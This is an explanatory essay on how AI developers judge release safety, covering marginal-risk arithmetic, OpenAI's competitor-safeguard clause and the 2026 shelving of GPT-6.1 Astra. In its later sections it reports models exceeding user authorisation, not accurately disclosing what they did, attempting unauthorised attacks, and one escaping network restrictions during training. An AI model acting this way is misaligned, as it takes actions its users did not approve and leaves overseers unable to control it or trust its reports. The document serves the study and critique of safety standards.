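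If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. That is a long time if the reference turned out to have a dangerous flaw, since the developer chose it for its similarity to the new model. But another rule may apply sooner. Developers must update a model's safety report within a reasonable time if they have grounds, such as a serious incident involving a similar model, to think that the case for its safety has been materially undermined.

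### What a release adds

A developer might also argue that releasing M would do little harm because people can already get the same help elsewhere. A release's *marginal risk* is the harm it adds to what would have happened anyway.

The Code relies on this idea in its security rules. Developers normally have to protect a model's parameters from theft, but they are exempt if the model is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. The marginal-risk argument is strong here because the alternative is free and its developer can't recall the copies, but it doesn't show that either model is safe.

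Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a certain kind of cyberattack. Without AI, 1% of them succeed. With help from either R or M, 5% would succeed, and using both would give no further advantage. If every attacker can use any model that is released, the results are:

| Models released | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Only R | 50 |
| Only M | 50 |
| Both | 50 |

If R is already out, releasing M adds no further attacks. The developer of R could say the same if M were already out. Each would be right, although the two models together cause 40 extra attacks a year. If each company expects the other to go ahead, both may release a model that neither would have released alone.

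The argument also depends on whether attackers can get the same help elsewhere. If R's price and account checks mean that only 400 of the 1,000 use it, there will be 26 successful attacks a year. If another 300 then use M, the number rises by 12 to 38, even though M is no more capable than R.

Marginal risk works differently when the danger comes from a model's own misbehaviour. An attacker who already has one good assistant may not need another, but break-ins by two companies' agents add up. If each company's agents break into ten organisations a year, there are twenty break-ins, and the second company can't excuse its ten by pointing to the first company's. It could reasonably claim to have reduced the harm only if its agents had replaced worse ones.

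So "Does releasing M add risk?" and "Is M safe?" are different questions, and a comparison with R can answer them only under different conditions:

| Question | A comparison with R can answer it if | It can't if |
|---|---|---|
| Does releasing M add risk? | M would replace R in the same uses, or give attackers nothing they can't already get from R. | M would bring in new users or new uses, or its failures would come on top of R's. |
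| Is M safe? | There is separate evidence that R is safe, and the tests cover the ways in which M differs. | Nobody knows how safe R is, or M can fail in ways that the tests miss. |

### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

Marginal risk can also be a reason to weaken the safeguards on a model. The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for managing severe risks, requires strong safeguards once a model reaches a "High" level of capability in areas such as AI self-improvement. The version from April 2025 also covers the possibility that another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements in that area, but only if:

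- it judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change; and
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI includes the last condition "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

There is a reasonable case for such a clause. Safeguards also block some legitimate users, such as biologists and people who defend computer networks. If attackers can get the same help from a competitor's model, strict safeguards may inconvenience these users without preventing many attacks. OpenAI argues that a competitor's release could limit how much its own safeguards reduce the risk.

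Fortune (2025) reported that the clause had drawn criticism. One weakness is that it is easy to be more protective than a careless rival. If a rival's safeguards stopped 20% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stopped 95%, OpenAI could let its rate fall to 30% and still meet the last condition. If every developer had the same clause, none would have to keep its safeguards much stronger than those of the most careless company.

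The condition about overall risk is therefore the important one. It would rule out the change if many attackers couldn't use the rival's model, as in the example where M added 12 attacks. But if all attackers could use it, OpenAI might truthfully say that weaker safeguards would add almost nothing to the risk. The overall risk would still be high, and it would be harder to reduce later. If the rival improved its safeguards, attackers could switch to OpenAI's model, and none of the three conditions explicitly requires OpenAI to restore the safeguards it had removed.

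Comparisons can affect OpenAI's decisions even when it doesn't use this clause. The group that advises its leadership on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. Knowing that baseline can help the group estimate how much harm a release would add, but not how often the new model's safeguards will fail.

OpenAI may change or remove the clause. In May 2026, the company still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026), but in August, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting it.

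### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October, because it fell short of the company's own standards. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests the model tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes relied on outside tools when this was unsafe.

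The bar here is an absolute standard, because a model can fall below it however badly its rivals behave. OpenAI could probably have found a rival that made GPT-6.1 look better. In AISI's simulated security exercises, for example, Claude Mythos 5 attempted unauthorised attacks almost twice as often as GPT-6 Astra, the model that GPT-6.1 was meant to follow. If GPT-6.1's rate had fallen between theirs, OpenAI could have called it safer than a leading competitor.

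However, the case doesn't clearly separate the two kinds of standard. Rai reports that GPT-6.1 was also more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, so a rule that required each model to be no worse than the last would have blocked its release too. The standards would have led to different decisions if GPT-6.1 had been slightly less deceptive than GPT-6 Astra but still below the bar.

The model had improved in one way. Jain said it was less prone to "laziness", which Mint describes as slacking off when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the danger that the model would persist with unauthorised actions. If persistence and staying within authority were averaged, GPT-6.1 might have come out ahead of GPT-6 Astra. A minimum standard for staying within authority prevents a gain in persistence from offsetting a loss of control.

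An absolute standard is useful only if it is set at the right level. Jain described the bar for models that reach users as "extremely high", in remarks that Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes from CNBC. Outsiders can't tell from that description how often a model may exceed its authority and still pass. If OpenAI published the limit and the tests before it had the results, outsiders could check that it hadn't changed the limit to pass a model it wanted to release.

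Even a good standard for release does not address risks that arise before release. Mint reports that on 20 September, a different OpenAI model got around its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours before it was stopped. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes protections for each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and further measures against misuse and misalignment after release.

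Holding back a model can also do harm if the model it would replace is worse. Suppose R causes 200 serious failures a year, M would cause 100 in the same uses, and the company's limit is 50. If the company rejects M and keeps R on the market, its customers will suffer 100 more failures a year than they would with M. The comparison gives the company a good reason to replace R with M for the time being, but no reason to call M safe. If the company could offer neither model without causing greater harm, its own limit would require that.
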